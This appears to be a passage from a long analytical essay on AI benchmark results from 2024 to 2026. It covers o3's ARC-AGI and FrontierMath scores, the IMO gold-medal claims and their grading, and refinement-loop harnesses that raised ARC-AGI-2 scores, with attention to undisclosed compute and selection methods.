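OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained o3-preview on 75% of the public training set (300 of the 400 puzzles), so ARC Prize marked the scores as "tuned". The training broke no rule, since those puzzles exist for that purpose and the semi-private puzzles were different. But it makes the result harder to interpret, because a model trained on 300 ARC puzzles has learned the format and many of the kinds of rule that their designers like to use. ARC Prize had no version of the model without that training for comparison, so nobody outside OpenAI knows how many points the training added. Pfister and Jud see a general gap in the benchmark, because its contests limit the computation spent on solving puzzles but not on preparing for them.

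OpenAI also did not disclose how it combined the samples. ARC allows two answers per puzzle, so the system had to reduce 1,024 candidates to at most two. It could have used a majority vote or a second model trained to score solutions. The samples were the same length in both runs, which is consistent with the model making independent attempts and the harness then choosing among them, but does not show how the harness chose. The selection method probably discarded some correct answers, since 1,024 attempts will often include one even on a puzzle that the model nearly always fails.

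Chollet suggested a more elaborate mechanism, though he made clear that he was speculating. In the passage Willison reproduces, Chollet guessed that o3 searches through possible chains of reasoning, guided by "some kind of evaluator model", much as the game-playing program AlphaZero searches through moves.

### The model OpenAI released

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and ARC Prize tested it within days. *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (ARC Prize, 2025) reports that o3 scored 41% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. At medium effort, o3 answered only 93 of the 100 puzzles, and ARC Prize marked the other seven wrong.

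At high effort, the model answered only 37 puzzles before failing or timing out. It got 82% of those right, close to o3-preview's result, but ARC Prize left the score off the leaderboard because the 37 were not a fair sample. Answers returned earlier were more often correct, and the unanswered puzzles tended to be ones that models also failed at lower effort. On puzzles the model solved at both settings, high effort mostly used more tokens to reach the same answer.

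OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model from o3-preview. It accepted images as well as text and had less test-time compute available, and OpenAI had adjusted it for chat and other products. OpenAI had not trained it directly on ARC puzzles, although ARC Prize thought some indirect exposure was likely because the public puzzles are widely available online. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* adds that OpenAI described the released model as smaller. It is not possible to determine how much each difference contributed to the 34-point drop between the models' best results.

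The retest better shows where the improvement over older models came from. The released o3 had no direct ARC training and used far less compute than o3-preview, yet it scored about ten times as high as GPT-4o. ARC Prize observed that models producing a single chain of reasoning had scored around 30% at best, and that scaling up earlier models did not easily explain the released o3's 53%. A large part of the advance therefore did not depend on the ARC training or on drawing 1,024 samples, though the last 20 or 30 points may have depended on both.

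### FrontierMath: 25% or 10%

FrontierMath comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. Expert mathematicians wrote its problems, and a typical one takes a specialist several hours to solve. The answers are numbers or other definite objects that a program can check. At o3's launch, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that every model then available scored less than 2%, while o3 "in aggressive test-time compute settings" could "get over 25%". He did not say what the settings were.

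Epoch AI published its own test of the released o3 on 18 April 2025, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*, and found a score of around 10%. The published accounts contain four possible explanations for the difference:

- The harness. Epoch AI thought that OpenAI might have used a more powerful one internally.
- Test-time compute. OpenAI might also have allowed the model more of it.
- The questions. OpenAI's result appears to have come from 180 problems in a November 2024 version of the benchmark, while Epoch AI used 290 problems from a version dated February 2025.
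- The model. As ARC Prize had learned, the released o3 was not the one OpenAI tested in December. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said in Candid.Technology's *OpenAI’s o3 model scores lower than initially promised* that the company had optimised the released version for cost and general usefulness.

OpenAI's December results suggest that compute explains much of the difference. They also included a lower figure for o3, which matched what Epoch AI later found, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, another reprinted TechCrunch story. If both December figures came from the same model and the same problems, running o3 with more generous settings was enough to raise its score from about 10% to 25%. OpenAI never published the details needed to check this. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, gave a similar account of a smaller model, o3-mini. According to *Don’t over-update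 on FrontierMath results*, he said that OpenAI's scores relied on far longer reasoning than users could get, and that the model often used the extra time to catch and correct its mistakes.

OpenAI's access to FrontierMath was another weakness of the December score. Epoch AI disclosed in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems and owned them. OpenAI also had the solutions, except those for a set of 50 problems that Epoch AI was still preparing. Epoch AI had needed OpenAI's permission to reveal its involvement, and many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know about the arrangement. The Decoder reported that Glazer believed OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but said Epoch AI "can't vouch for it" before testing the model on the held-back problems. The 25% was thus OpenAI's own measurement, on questions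 whose answers it had, with an undisclosed harness and budget. None of this is evidence of cheating, but it means that Epoch AI's 10% was the first figure from anyone other than OpenAI.

The best FrontierMath score later rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). On Tier 4, a later set of exceptionally hard problems, OpenAI reported 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra, which is consistent with solving 40 of the 41 non-public problems.

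Epoch AI revised FrontierMath in June 2026 to address errors in 42% of its problems, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. It corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. Scores from before and after the revision are not strictly comparable, and some of the problems that o3 and its contemporaries appeared to fail may have been faulty. Epoch AI now publishes its test conditions in detail. A model can run Python code, has a limit of one million tokens per problem, and must submit its single answer once it has used 660,000.

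Epoch AI now also tests models on problems that nobody has solved. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 conjectures by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. All models use the same published harness and a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, and the four others scored zero. Adamczewski and Bloom fixed the budget and the list of problems in advance because announcements of AI discoveries often omit the failed attempts and the cost. These omissions were also a problem with o3's 25% score.

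### A breakthrough, but not AGI

ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, took part in the December launch. He compared o3's score of 87.5% with a human threshold of 85% and called passing it a major milestone. His claim was about one test, and it was generous, since both people who had tried the private puzzles scored well above 85%. OpenAI did not declare o3 to be AGI, but the economist Tyler Cowen did on his blog on 16 April 2025, the day the product came out. He was dismissive of benchmarks and based his judgment on asking the released model questions, not on either of the December scores.

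Chollet, who had doubted for years that language models could handle new problems, called the ARC result "a genuine breakthrough". Language models' scores on ARC-AGI-1 had risen from 0% to 5% in the four years between GPT-3 and GPT-4o. He believed the older models could only retrieve and apply patterns they had learned in training, while o3 could combine such patterns into a new procedure for each puzzle by writing the procedure out as a chain of reasoning and following it.

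Chollet nonetheless wrote, "I don't think o3 is AGI yet", mainly because the model failed some puzzles that people find very easy. In one that Willison shows, the solver only has to draw lines between pairs of blue squares and recolour the rectangles that the lines cross. Chollet also said that ARC-AGI was "not an acid test for AGI", and predicted that o3 might score below 30% on its successor even with a large budget, while a smart person would score over 95%. The released o3 scored under 3% on that successor, ARC-AGI-2. Chollet may have been too optimistic about people, since the average test-taker scored 60%, according to Vahdati and colleagues.

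Pfister and Jud, two researchers at the Swiss institute Lab42, argue that o3 achieved its score through effective search, using knowledge and computing power, rather than through intelligence. They define intelligence as the ability to achieve diverse goals in diverse and unfamiliar worlds, efficiently and with little prior knowledge. They argue that two features of ARC puzzles let a system solve them without most of this ability. Every rule combines operations from a small basic set, so the solver never has to work out how to represent the problem. The solver can also test any number of guesses against the example pairs before submitting one. A machine can therefore succeed by "massive trialling". Most problems outside mathematics and games do not permit this. For example, pressing the wrong buttons on a coffee machine spoils the drink.

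In response to the charge of brute force, Chollet wrote that nobody could have obtained these results by giving GPT-4 more compute. Greenblatt's experiments allow a rough test of that claim. With a good harness, more compute took GPT-4o from 5% to 43% on the semi-private puzzles, but on his trend line it would have needed about two million programs per puzzle to reach 70% on the public set. o3-preview scored 82.8% on the public set with six samples. Comparing sample counts overstates o3's advantage, because each of its attempts was far longer than a short Python program, and Greenblatt's trend is unreliable when extrapolated that far. Even so, the comparison supports Chollet's claim, and GPT-4o also had the advantage of hand-written prompts and an interpreter that checked its work.

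Six attempts per puzzle is hardly massive trialling, although o3 could do a great deal of trial and error within 56,000 tokens of reasoning. Pfister and Jud support their account of o3's method by quoting Chollet on its search through "an enormous number of paths", but Chollet was speculating about the mechanism. The FrontierMath results also fit their view poorly, because o3's score apparently more than doubled with a larger budget even though the problems have no example pairs for testing guesses.

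Vahdati and colleagues make a stronger case against the benchmark than against the model. Success on a puzzle that allows unlimited checking is weak evidence of ability on tasks where the first attempt counts. They describe a network, the Tiny Recursive Model, that scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 with seven million parameters (adjustable numbers), a minute fraction of the size of a commercial language model. It beat the released o3 set to low effort, yet nobody would call it generally intelligent. Chollet and his critics agree that a high score on ARC-AGI-1 is not enough to support a claim of AGI.

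### Reading a chart with a logarithmic cost axis

ARC Prize charted o3's scores against the cost per puzzle, using a logarithmic horizontal axis on which each equal step to the right multiplied the cost by ten. *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (Forethought, 2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, explains why this misleads people. Scientists often use a logarithmic vertical axis to fit rapid growth onto a page, and a straight line on such a chart understates the growth. With a logarithmic horizontal axis, a straight line means that each further gain of the same size costs several times as much as the one before. On an ordinary axis, if the larger o3 run were one metre from zero, the smaller run would be six millimetres from zero.

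One would expect brute force to have exponentially rising costs. Ord pointed to *Large Language Monkeys*, in which plain repeated sampling produced much the same straight lines between about 20% and 80%. He thought o3 was probably better than brute force, but OpenAI's charts could not show how much better because they never showed o1 and o3 at the same cost. The cheaper o3 run used over ten times as much computation as the cheapest o1 run, and the larger one used over a thousand times as much. Part of the gain also came from training on ARC puzzles, which o1 had not had. Ord wrote that to demonstrate progress, a company should test its old and new models over overlapping ranges of cost and add lines for brute force and for people. A better model would then have a steeper line, or one that levelled off at a higher score.

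The April retest provided some of the missing comparison. The Decoder reported that the released o3 scored about 20 points above o1 on ARC-AGI-1 and was more cost-effective. That supports Ord's guess that o3 was a real improvement, but it suggests a smaller gain than the jump from o1's 32% to o3's 87.5% in December.

Ord also forecast how quickly the cost would fall. The larger run cost about $3,000 a puzzle, while an untrained person would do the same work for about $3. Better algorithms were cutting the computation needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year, and hardware was getting about 1.4 times cheaper, so costs should fall roughly fourfold a year, or a thousandfold in five years. He concluded that OpenAI had shown what an ordinary budget would buy in about 2030, and that the jump from o1 to o3 did not represent three months of progress. His best guess was that AI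 would score above 88% for what a person would cost in less than six years.

Vahdati and colleagues report that by February 2026, about 14 months after o3's launch estimate, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.0% at $1.88 a puzzle. The cost had fallen by a factor of about 1,800 from that estimate, while Ord's trend implied a factor of five. Ord (2025) remarked that many people had told him o3's price would soon come down, but that when he checked in April 2025 it had risen tenfold. The price rose because ARC Prize had switched to o1-pro prices, which it later stopped using, while the computation behind the score had not changed.

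The forecast failed because it assumed that systems would keep solving the puzzles the same way, only more cheaply. Vahdati and colleagues attribute most of the fall in cost to "reduced test-time parallelism", meaning that newer systems draw far fewer than 1,024 samples. Laboratories had trained models that could usually do in one attempt what o3-preview had needed hundreds of attempts to do. The colour codes in Gemini's reasoning suggest that some of that training may have involved puzzles much like ARC's. If so, the fall in cost overstates how much cheaper it has become to solve an unfamiliar problem.

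Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, a reply to Ord, reserves the term "inference scaling" for gains that come from spending more relative to what a person would cost. *We are in a new paradigm of AI progress*, an essay from the time of the launch, put the human cost at $5 to $10 a puzzle. Using the launch cost estimates, the smaller o3-preview run cost two to four times as much as a person, and the larger run cost several hundred times as much. The 11.8 points the larger run gained over the smaller one were therefore purely inference scaling. Opus 4.6 scored higher than either run for less than a person would charge, so its advantage must have come from something other than inference scaling.

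## Gold medals at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students, requires written proofs that experts have to grade, unlike FrontierMath, whose answers a program can check. On 19 July 2025, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had scored 35 of 42 points on that year's problems, enough for a gold medal. Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later. Around the same time, outside researchers gave the six problems to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a publicly available model. It earned about 13 points with one harness and solved five of the six problems with another.

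### The contest and the forecasts

Each country sends a team of six students. On each of two days, they have four and a half hours to solve three problems with pen and paper. They may ask invigilators about the wording of a problem, but may not talk to one another or to their team leader. Each problem is worth seven points. The medal cutoffs change each year because they depend on how the contestants do. *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices* (Myers, 2026) quotes the rule that normally at most half the contestants receive medals, with golds, silvers and bronzes in a ratio of roughly 1:2:3. About one contestant in twelve therefore wins gold. In 2025, a gold medal required 35 points, equivalent to five complete solutions.

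The problems are new each year and notoriously hard, so many people tried to forecast when an AI would win gold. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), a commentary on the results, reproduces the median predicted date over time, which moved from 2043 in July 2021 to 2029 a year later and 2026 by July 2024. Prediction markets still implied that a gold in 2025 was unlikely.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, who both write about AI risk, bet in February 2022 on whether an AI would win IMO gold by 2025. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano put the chance of a gold between 2022 and 2025 below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Christiano put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem below 4%. They bet credibility, measured in bits. Using probabilities of 16% and 8%, a gold would earn Yudkowsky log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit, and no gold would earn Christiano log₂(0.92/0.84),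 or about 0.13 bits. Christiano also wrote that a gold might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%.

The bet took its conditions, including human time limits, from the IMO Grand Challenge, a proposed Olympiad for AI. Yudkowsky objected to the condition that developers must release the AI publicly before the exam, which would have ruled out both companies' systems in 2025. Christiano later explained, in a comment reproduced in *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, that he had been predicting whether an AI built before the contest could win gold. On that reading, Yudkowsky won if the companies had finished their models before the exam, which neither announcement states. Both systems failed on problem 6, the hardest, so Christiano's other prediction was correct.

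### DeepMind's silver medal in 2024

Google DeepMind had come close to gold a year earlier with two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2. Together they solved four of the six problems at the 2024 Olympiad and scored 28 points, a silver-medal result. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that the systems, unlike students, needed experts to translate the problems into formal languages such as Lean and then took two to three days to produce solutions.

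Translation into Lean gave AlphaProof a reliable verifier, because a computer can check Lean proofs. Greenblatt had the same kind of verifier for ARC puzzles. A system that writes its proofs in English has no such check and must evaluate its own arguments.

### The July 2025 announcements

Both companies used language models that read the official problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. OpenAI said in a statement, reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, that its model worked under "the same rules as human contestants", with two 4.5-hour sessions and no tools or internet. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, added that the model did not use retrieval. According to Luong and Lockhart, DeepMind's system, an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, also finished within the 4.5-hour limit. Each system solved problems 1 to 5.

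Deep Think explores several possible solutions at the same time and combines them before it answers. Brown told Reuters, in *Google clinches milestone gold at global math competition* (2025), that OpenAI had also run many lines of reasoning in parallel and had let its model think for longer. He called the run very expensive but would not give the cost. The commentary on the results includes a guess, made with 80% confidence, that it cost over $1 million. Neither company said how many attempts its system made in parallel. OpenAI did not explain how its system arrived at one proof per problem, and DeepMind said only that its system combined solutions.

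DeepMind said that it had trained this version of Gemini further on theorem-proving data, given it "access to a curated corpus of high-quality solutions" and put general tips on IMO problems into its instructions. It did not specify in its announcement whether the model could consult the corpus during the exam. If it could, it had a form of retrieval that no student has. OpenAI's Jerry Tworek said that his company had done "very little IMO-specific work" and had used "no evaluation harness". Some software must have managed the parallel reasoning, so he presumably meant that OpenAI had built nothing specially for this test.

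The grading also differed. OpenAI did not officially enter and recruited its own judges. Three former IMO medallists marked each proof and had to agree on the score. DeepMind arranged for IMO coordinators, who mark the students' scripts, to grade its proofs. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed DeepMind's 35 points. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* reported that he also said the organisation "cannot validate the methods", including the amount of computation and any human involvement.

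Some of the people who ran the contest objected to calling the grading "official". *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* described company representatives carrying laptops around the closing party and asking coordinators to mark proofs on the spot. Normal marking uses a confidential scheme and involves discussion with team leaders and other coordinators. *IMO 2025* (2025), a blog post by someone who set and graded problems that year, called claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best". Before the contest, Joseph Myers had argued in an online exchange (Myers and Buzzard, 2025) that a fair comparison with students requires using the same unpublished mark schemes.

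These objections matter less for the 35 points than they would for a score based on partial credit. Both companies published their proofs, and a complete proof earns seven points under any scheme. In the discussion below the coordinator's post, one reader who had worked through several of the proofs thought they would get full marks, although OpenAI's were oddly written and sometimes circular. It is less clear how the systems produced the proofs.

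### Gemini 2.5 Pro in two harnesses

The two tests of the public Gemini model give a better view of the harness, because outsiders ran them and described what they did. *MathArena* (2025) presents a project that tests models on new competitions soon after the problems come out, before they can enter the training data. Its IMO test used "best-of-32" selection:

1. Gemini wrote 32 separate proofs for a problem.
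2. Gemini then compared the proofs in pairs, in a knockout tournament, until one remained.
3. Human judges marked that proof out of seven.
4. The team repeated the procedure four times for each problem and averaged the marks.

Gemini scored about 31%, or 13 points, well short of the 19 needed for bronze, but it was the best of the models MathArena tested before the companies made their announcements.

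Huang and Yang, in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, had Gemini criticise and repair its proofs. Their harness is a refinement loop in which the same model plays both author and critic:

1. Gemini writes a first solution, under instructions that put rigour ahead of reaching an answer.
2. It reviews and improves its own draft.
3. With a different prompt, it acts as a verifier. It goes through the proof line by line and lists the problems, separating outright errors from steps that need more justification.
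4. It revises the proof in response to the list, and the harness returns to step 3.
5. The harness accepts a proof that passes the check five times in a row. If serious problems persist after many rounds, it abandons the proof and starts again.

This produced solutions to problems 1 to 5, the same five that the companies' unreleased models had solved. Full marks on all five would give a score of 35.

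A knockout tournament only selects among finished proofs, and it fails if Gemini picks a bad one, whereas a loop can repair a proof that is nearly right. The loop also lets the model reason for longer in total, because Gemini 2.5 Pro can do only a limited amount of reasoning in one call, and the limit resets with each new call to review or revise. The 32 separate attempts also used a lot of computation, but no attempt could build on another.

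The 22-point gap overstates the effect of the loop. Huang and Yang checked their own proofs, while MathArena used independent judges. MathArena averaged four runs, whereas the pipeline needed to succeed only once on each problem. The total computation also differed. In the first version of the work, the prompts contained hints. Readers of the coordinator's post noticed that Huang and Yang had suggested induction for problem 1 and analytic geometry for problem 2. An experienced contestant might try both methods anyway, but contestants get no such hints during the exam.

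Most of the gap probably remains after these corrections. Without problems 1 and 2, the pipeline would still have three solutions and 21 points, eight more than Gemini's average in MathArena's test. Huang and Yang later also got five solutions with each of two other models, xAI's Grok-4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, whose best-of-32 scores were 21% and 38%. The GPT-5 result is the weakest evidence of the three because OpenAI released the model after the contest, when the solutions were already online. None of the three models solved problem 6 with the pipeline, so it seems to have helped with problems the models could already nearly solve.

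Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* similarly argues that the five problems the companies' own systems solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve. Gemini 2.5 Pro had solved one of the harder of the five in the best of its four MathArena runs. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI also noted that problem 3 was unusually easy for its position, since over 15% of contestants solved it, a higher share than for any problem 3 in the previous ten years. With a harder problem 3, the same systems might have missed gold.

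### Tao's argument about the format

Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, and a former IMO gold medallist, responded to the announcements by asking how a human team's results would change if its leader could alter the contest format. He wrote that a student who might not reliably reach bronze under normal conditions could reliably win gold under some altered formats. He declined to comment on any result whose method the company had not disclosed before the contest, and later added that he had no single company in mind.

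In one of his changes, all six students attempt every problem and the leader submits only the best solution to each. Suppose that each student has a 30% chance of solving any problem and gets nothing for a failed attempt. A student working alone then averages 12.6 points, below the 2025 bronze cutoff. The chance that at least one of six students solves a problem is 1 − 0.7⁶, or 88%, so the leader's submissions average 37 points, above the gold cutoff. Real problems vary in difficulty, and students tend to fail on the same ones, so the actual gain would be smaller.

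Tao's changes apply to the two announced results as follows:

| Change to the format | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Days per problem, or a machine that speeds up time | 4.5-hour sessions; amount of computation undisclosed | 4.5-hour limit; amount of computation undisclosed |
| Leader rewrites the questions | No, official wording | No, official wording |
| Calculators, proof software, textbooks or internet | None | A corpus of solutions; tools not mentioned |
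| Students work on a problem together | Parallel reasoning | Parallel reasoning, with solutions combined |
| Leader gives hints | None mentioned | General tips on IMO problems |
| Leader submits only the best attempt | Undisclosed | Undisclosed, apart from the combining of solutions |
| Team withdraws silently if it fails | Possible, since OpenAI had not entered | Possible, since no formal rules covered AI entries |

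Three of the changes closely match DeepMind's 2024 silver-medal result, which involved days of work, rewritten questions and proof software. The companies had dropped all three by 2025, which was real progress. The remaining difference was mostly parallel computation. A 4.5-hour limit constrains a system differently when it can run on thousands of processors at once, and Tao's time machine is a fair description of this.

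OpenAI's Alexander Wei addressed selective submission, at least for problem 6, where the model submitted nothing. He said the model "knew" it had no correct solution, but he would not go into much detail about the setup. If he was right, OpenAI's system could to some extent tell good proofs from bad ones, an ability Gemini lacked in MathArena's knockout. Brown said that OpenAI had declined the IMO's invitation to a version of the contest in Lean because it was working on natural language, and that the IMO had never offered it a natural-language option. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, pointed to the grading by IMO coordinators. Neither company supplied the missing figures on computation and selection.

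The commentary on the results treats Tao's objections as valid but secondary. Nearly all high-school students would still score zero with most of these advantages, and an AI that can run many copies of itself in parallel can also do so in real use. On this view, the format matters mainly when comparing systems of similar ability.

That is right about ordinary students, but the range in which the format matters is wide. Like the student in Tao's example, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell short of bronze in one harness and reached the level of gold in another, with the same weights. The 2025 results therefore establish that AI systems could produce gold-medal proofs within the time limit, but not that either company's model would have won gold with one attempt per problem, or that one company's model was better than the other's.

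### The 2026 Olympiad

AI companies could enter the 2026 Olympiad in Shanghai under clearer rules. Students sat the exam on 15 and 16 July. AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports that the companies received the problems only afterwards and had to submit their solutions within a time limit. The Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu (RedNote) said that the rules strictly prohibited human intervention and that IMO organisers graded the solutions. Such a ban rules out the leader's hints. The rules that AFP describes do not limit computation or parallel attempts.

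RedNote's model, dots-note-3.0, scored all 42 points. Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that the model was the lightest of the three in its family and still in beta, and that RedNote said it would release it openly. Huawei also announced a perfect score for its system Celia. Only seven of the 666 students earned a perfect score.

Other leading models did as well in unofficial tests. Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, gave the problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI and reported 42 points for each. AFP's account omits how he ran the models and who graded the answers. *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents* (2026), from the coding-assistant company Cline, gives more detail about Cline's own test, which ran eight models in the same harness. The models' only tool was for submitting a solution, and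 the graders did not know which model had written each proof. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 42. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a much cheaper model, scored 30 at a cost of 12 cents.

Thirty points was enough for gold in 2026, when the cutoff was 29, but would have been five points short in 2025. It is more than twice what Gemini 2.5 Pro scored in 2025 with a tournament to choose among 32 attempts per problem. The scores are not strictly comparable because the problems differ. But the perfect scores in Cline's test and elsewhere suggest that, within a year, models could do much of what Huang and Yang's loop had done for Gemini.

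## Refinement loops built on commercial models: ARC-AGI-2

When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, leading models could solve only a few percent of its puzzles. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 led ARC Prize's mid-2025 table with 8.6%. OpenAI's o3 scored 6.5% at high effort, and o3-pro scored 4.9% although it cost nine times as much. About a year after the launch, the best models scored around 85%. For part of that time, people who had built a harness around another company's model held the record.

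| Date | System | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 8.6% | $1.93 |
| Summer 2025 | GPT-5, high effort | 9.9% | $0.73 |
| Summer 2025 | Grok 4 | about 16% | $2 to $4 |
| September 2025 | Berman's loop, using Grok 4 | 29.4% | about $30 |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 |
| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 45% | about $77 |
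| December 2025 | Poetiq's loop, using Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | about $31 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% | $15.72 |
| Early 2026 | Land's system, using several models | 72.9% | $38.99 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think, new version | 84.6% | $13.62 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 85.0% | $1.87 |

ARC Prize measured all of these except the last, which the AI product directory There's An AI For That lists as self-reported. GPT-5.5 cost slightly less per puzzle than Claude Opus 4 and scored ten times as high. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports that OpenAI's next model passed 90% in July 2026 at negligible cost.

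ARC Prize's human score of 100% is for a group, so it is hard to say when these systems passed the level of an individual person. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, an essay written around GPT-5.2's release, estimates that level from ARC Prize's data. About 4.8 people solved the average semi-private puzzle, out of nine or ten who tried it, so the average success rate was 53% or lower. Poetiq's 54% would then be just above the average person's score, though below the 60% that ARC Prize gives elsewhere. The average may also understate what people can do, because participants had 90 minutes and earned $5 for each puzzle they solved, which gave them a reason to skip the hard ones.

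### Inside a refinement loop

Berman, whose evolving Python programs had held the ARC-AGI-1 record for two weeks in 2024, returned in September 2025 with a system that evolved instructions in plain English. He had found that many ARC-AGI-2 rules were too complicated to express neatly in code. Berman describes these steps, all carried out by xAI's Grok 4:

1. The model writes 30 candidate sets of instructions for turning an input grid into its output.
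2. Separate calls to the model apply each candidate to the puzzle's examples, as if the answers were unknown. The harness compares the results with the true outputs and gives partial credit for correct cells.
3. If no candidate is perfect, the five best go back to the model one at a time. It sees the grid that each candidate produced, the correct grid and a map of the differences, and revises the instructions.
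4. If there is still no perfect candidate, the harness puts the five best into one prompt and asks for five new versions that combine their strengths.
5. The search ends when a candidate gets every example right, or after 40 candidates. The model then applies the best instructions to the test grid.

Combining candidates did not always help. Grok 4 reasoned at such length that including more than two sets of instructions could exceed its token limit, and the extra material sometimes made its reasoning worse. Berman also saw models keep describing an asymmetrical object as symmetrical even after feedback corrected the mistake.

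Instructions written in English are also harder to check exactly. A Python interpreter runs a program as written, but a model may misapply good instructions, so the harness can reject a correct rule. Poetiq, a startup whose system ARC Prize verified in December, continued to use code. In its published settings, Poetiq (2025) runs one, two or eight solvers in parallel on Gemini 3 Pro, each for up to ten rounds. The largest version can therefore try about 80 programs on a puzzle, a hundredth of the number Greenblatt's system used.

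The voting code by Hale (2025) then groups solvers that produced the same output for the test grids. It ranks groups with at least one program that passed every example above groups with none. A solver that failed an example still gets a vote if its output matches the output of a solver that passed. Suppose five of eight solvers pass, three with output A and two with output B. If two of the three failed solvers also gave B, then B wins by four votes to three. The code puts one answer from each group at the top of its list, so ARC's two permitted attempts go to different outputs.

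The loop described in *Beating ARC-AGI-2 with Code Evolution* (2026), by the AI company Imbue, also guards against false positives, which are programs that pass every example but fail on the test grid. In one puzzle, every example has a red dividing line with a pattern to its left, but one test grid has a green line with the pattern to its right. The loop therefore bases only 90% of a program's score on the examples. Another 7% comes from a model's judgment of whether the program suits the test grids, and 3% rewards simpler code with fewer fixed colours and numbers.

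### The same model with and without the loop

| Loop | Model | Puzzles | Model alone | With loop | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berman | Grok 4 | Semi-private | about 16% | 29.4% | 16% |
| Poetiq | Gemini 3 Pro | Semi-private | 31% | 54% | 33% |
| Imbue | Kimi K2.5 | Public | 12.1% | 34.0% | 25% |
| Imbue | Gemini 3 Flash | Public | 34.0% | 61.4% | 42% |
| Imbue | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Public | 88.1% | 95.1% | 59% |

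The last column gives the share of each model's unsolved puzzles that the loop solved. Imbue's loop added the fewest points to the strongest model, but that model had little room to improve, and the loop solved more than half of the puzzles it had failed. For the weakest model, the loop solved a quarter. This is consistent with the Mathematical Olympiad results, where a loop helped most with problems that a model could already nearly solve.

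Berman's and Poetiq's gains were expensive. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists $3,648 for Berman's whole run, or about $30 for each of the 120 puzzles. The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI* gives $2 to $4 a puzzle for Grok 4 alone, so Berman's run cost eight to fifteen times as much. Poetiq's system cost 38 times as much as Gemini 3 Pro alone. More careful design could save a lot of money. Two weeks before Berman, Eric Pang scored 26.0% for $476 with a loop that built a library of reusable Python programs. Berman solved about four more puzzles than Pang for nearly eight times the money. Imbue kept its costs between $2.42 and $8.71 a puzzle by stopping as soon as it had two high-scoring programs.

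The scores also vary from run to run. *Compositional Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) reports 26.6% from an independent run of Berman's system on the public puzzles, compared with his verified 29.4%. The difference is three or four puzzles out of 120, so the result broadly supports his score.

None of these comparisons gave the model alone the same budget as the loop, so they do not separate the benefit of feedback from the benefit of extra attempts. In *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026), Johan Land, an independent researcher, found that feedback could do harm, because repeated revision tied a model to its early ideas and reduced the variety of candidate solutions. His system instead generates up to 29 independent solutions by reasoning in text, from images and in code. Three judges, each a call to a model, then read all the reasoning together and pick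 their top two answers. On the public puzzles, this solved seven more test grids than a majority vote, and the judging accounted for 13% of the system's total cost.

Land's finding is evidence against one kind of loop more than against refinement loops in general. Imbue also worried about losing variety, so its harness keeps a population of programs, prompts for both small edits and complete reinterpretations, and rejects any revision that leaves every output unchanged. With those precautions, feedback and additional attempts together still produced large gains.

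### Search behind the provider's interface

ARC Prize's technical report on its 2025 contest, *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), treats the refinement loop as the year's main theme. It defines the loop as repeatedly turning one program into a slightly better one using a feedback signal. This definition covers Berman's instructions, Pang's Python, methods that adjust a network's weights during the test, and even a model's private reasoning, which Chollet and colleagues regard as a program written in ordinary language. The report quotes a passage in which Claude Opus 4.5 writes that its current solution might break one of a puzzle's constraints and that it will examine the grid again.

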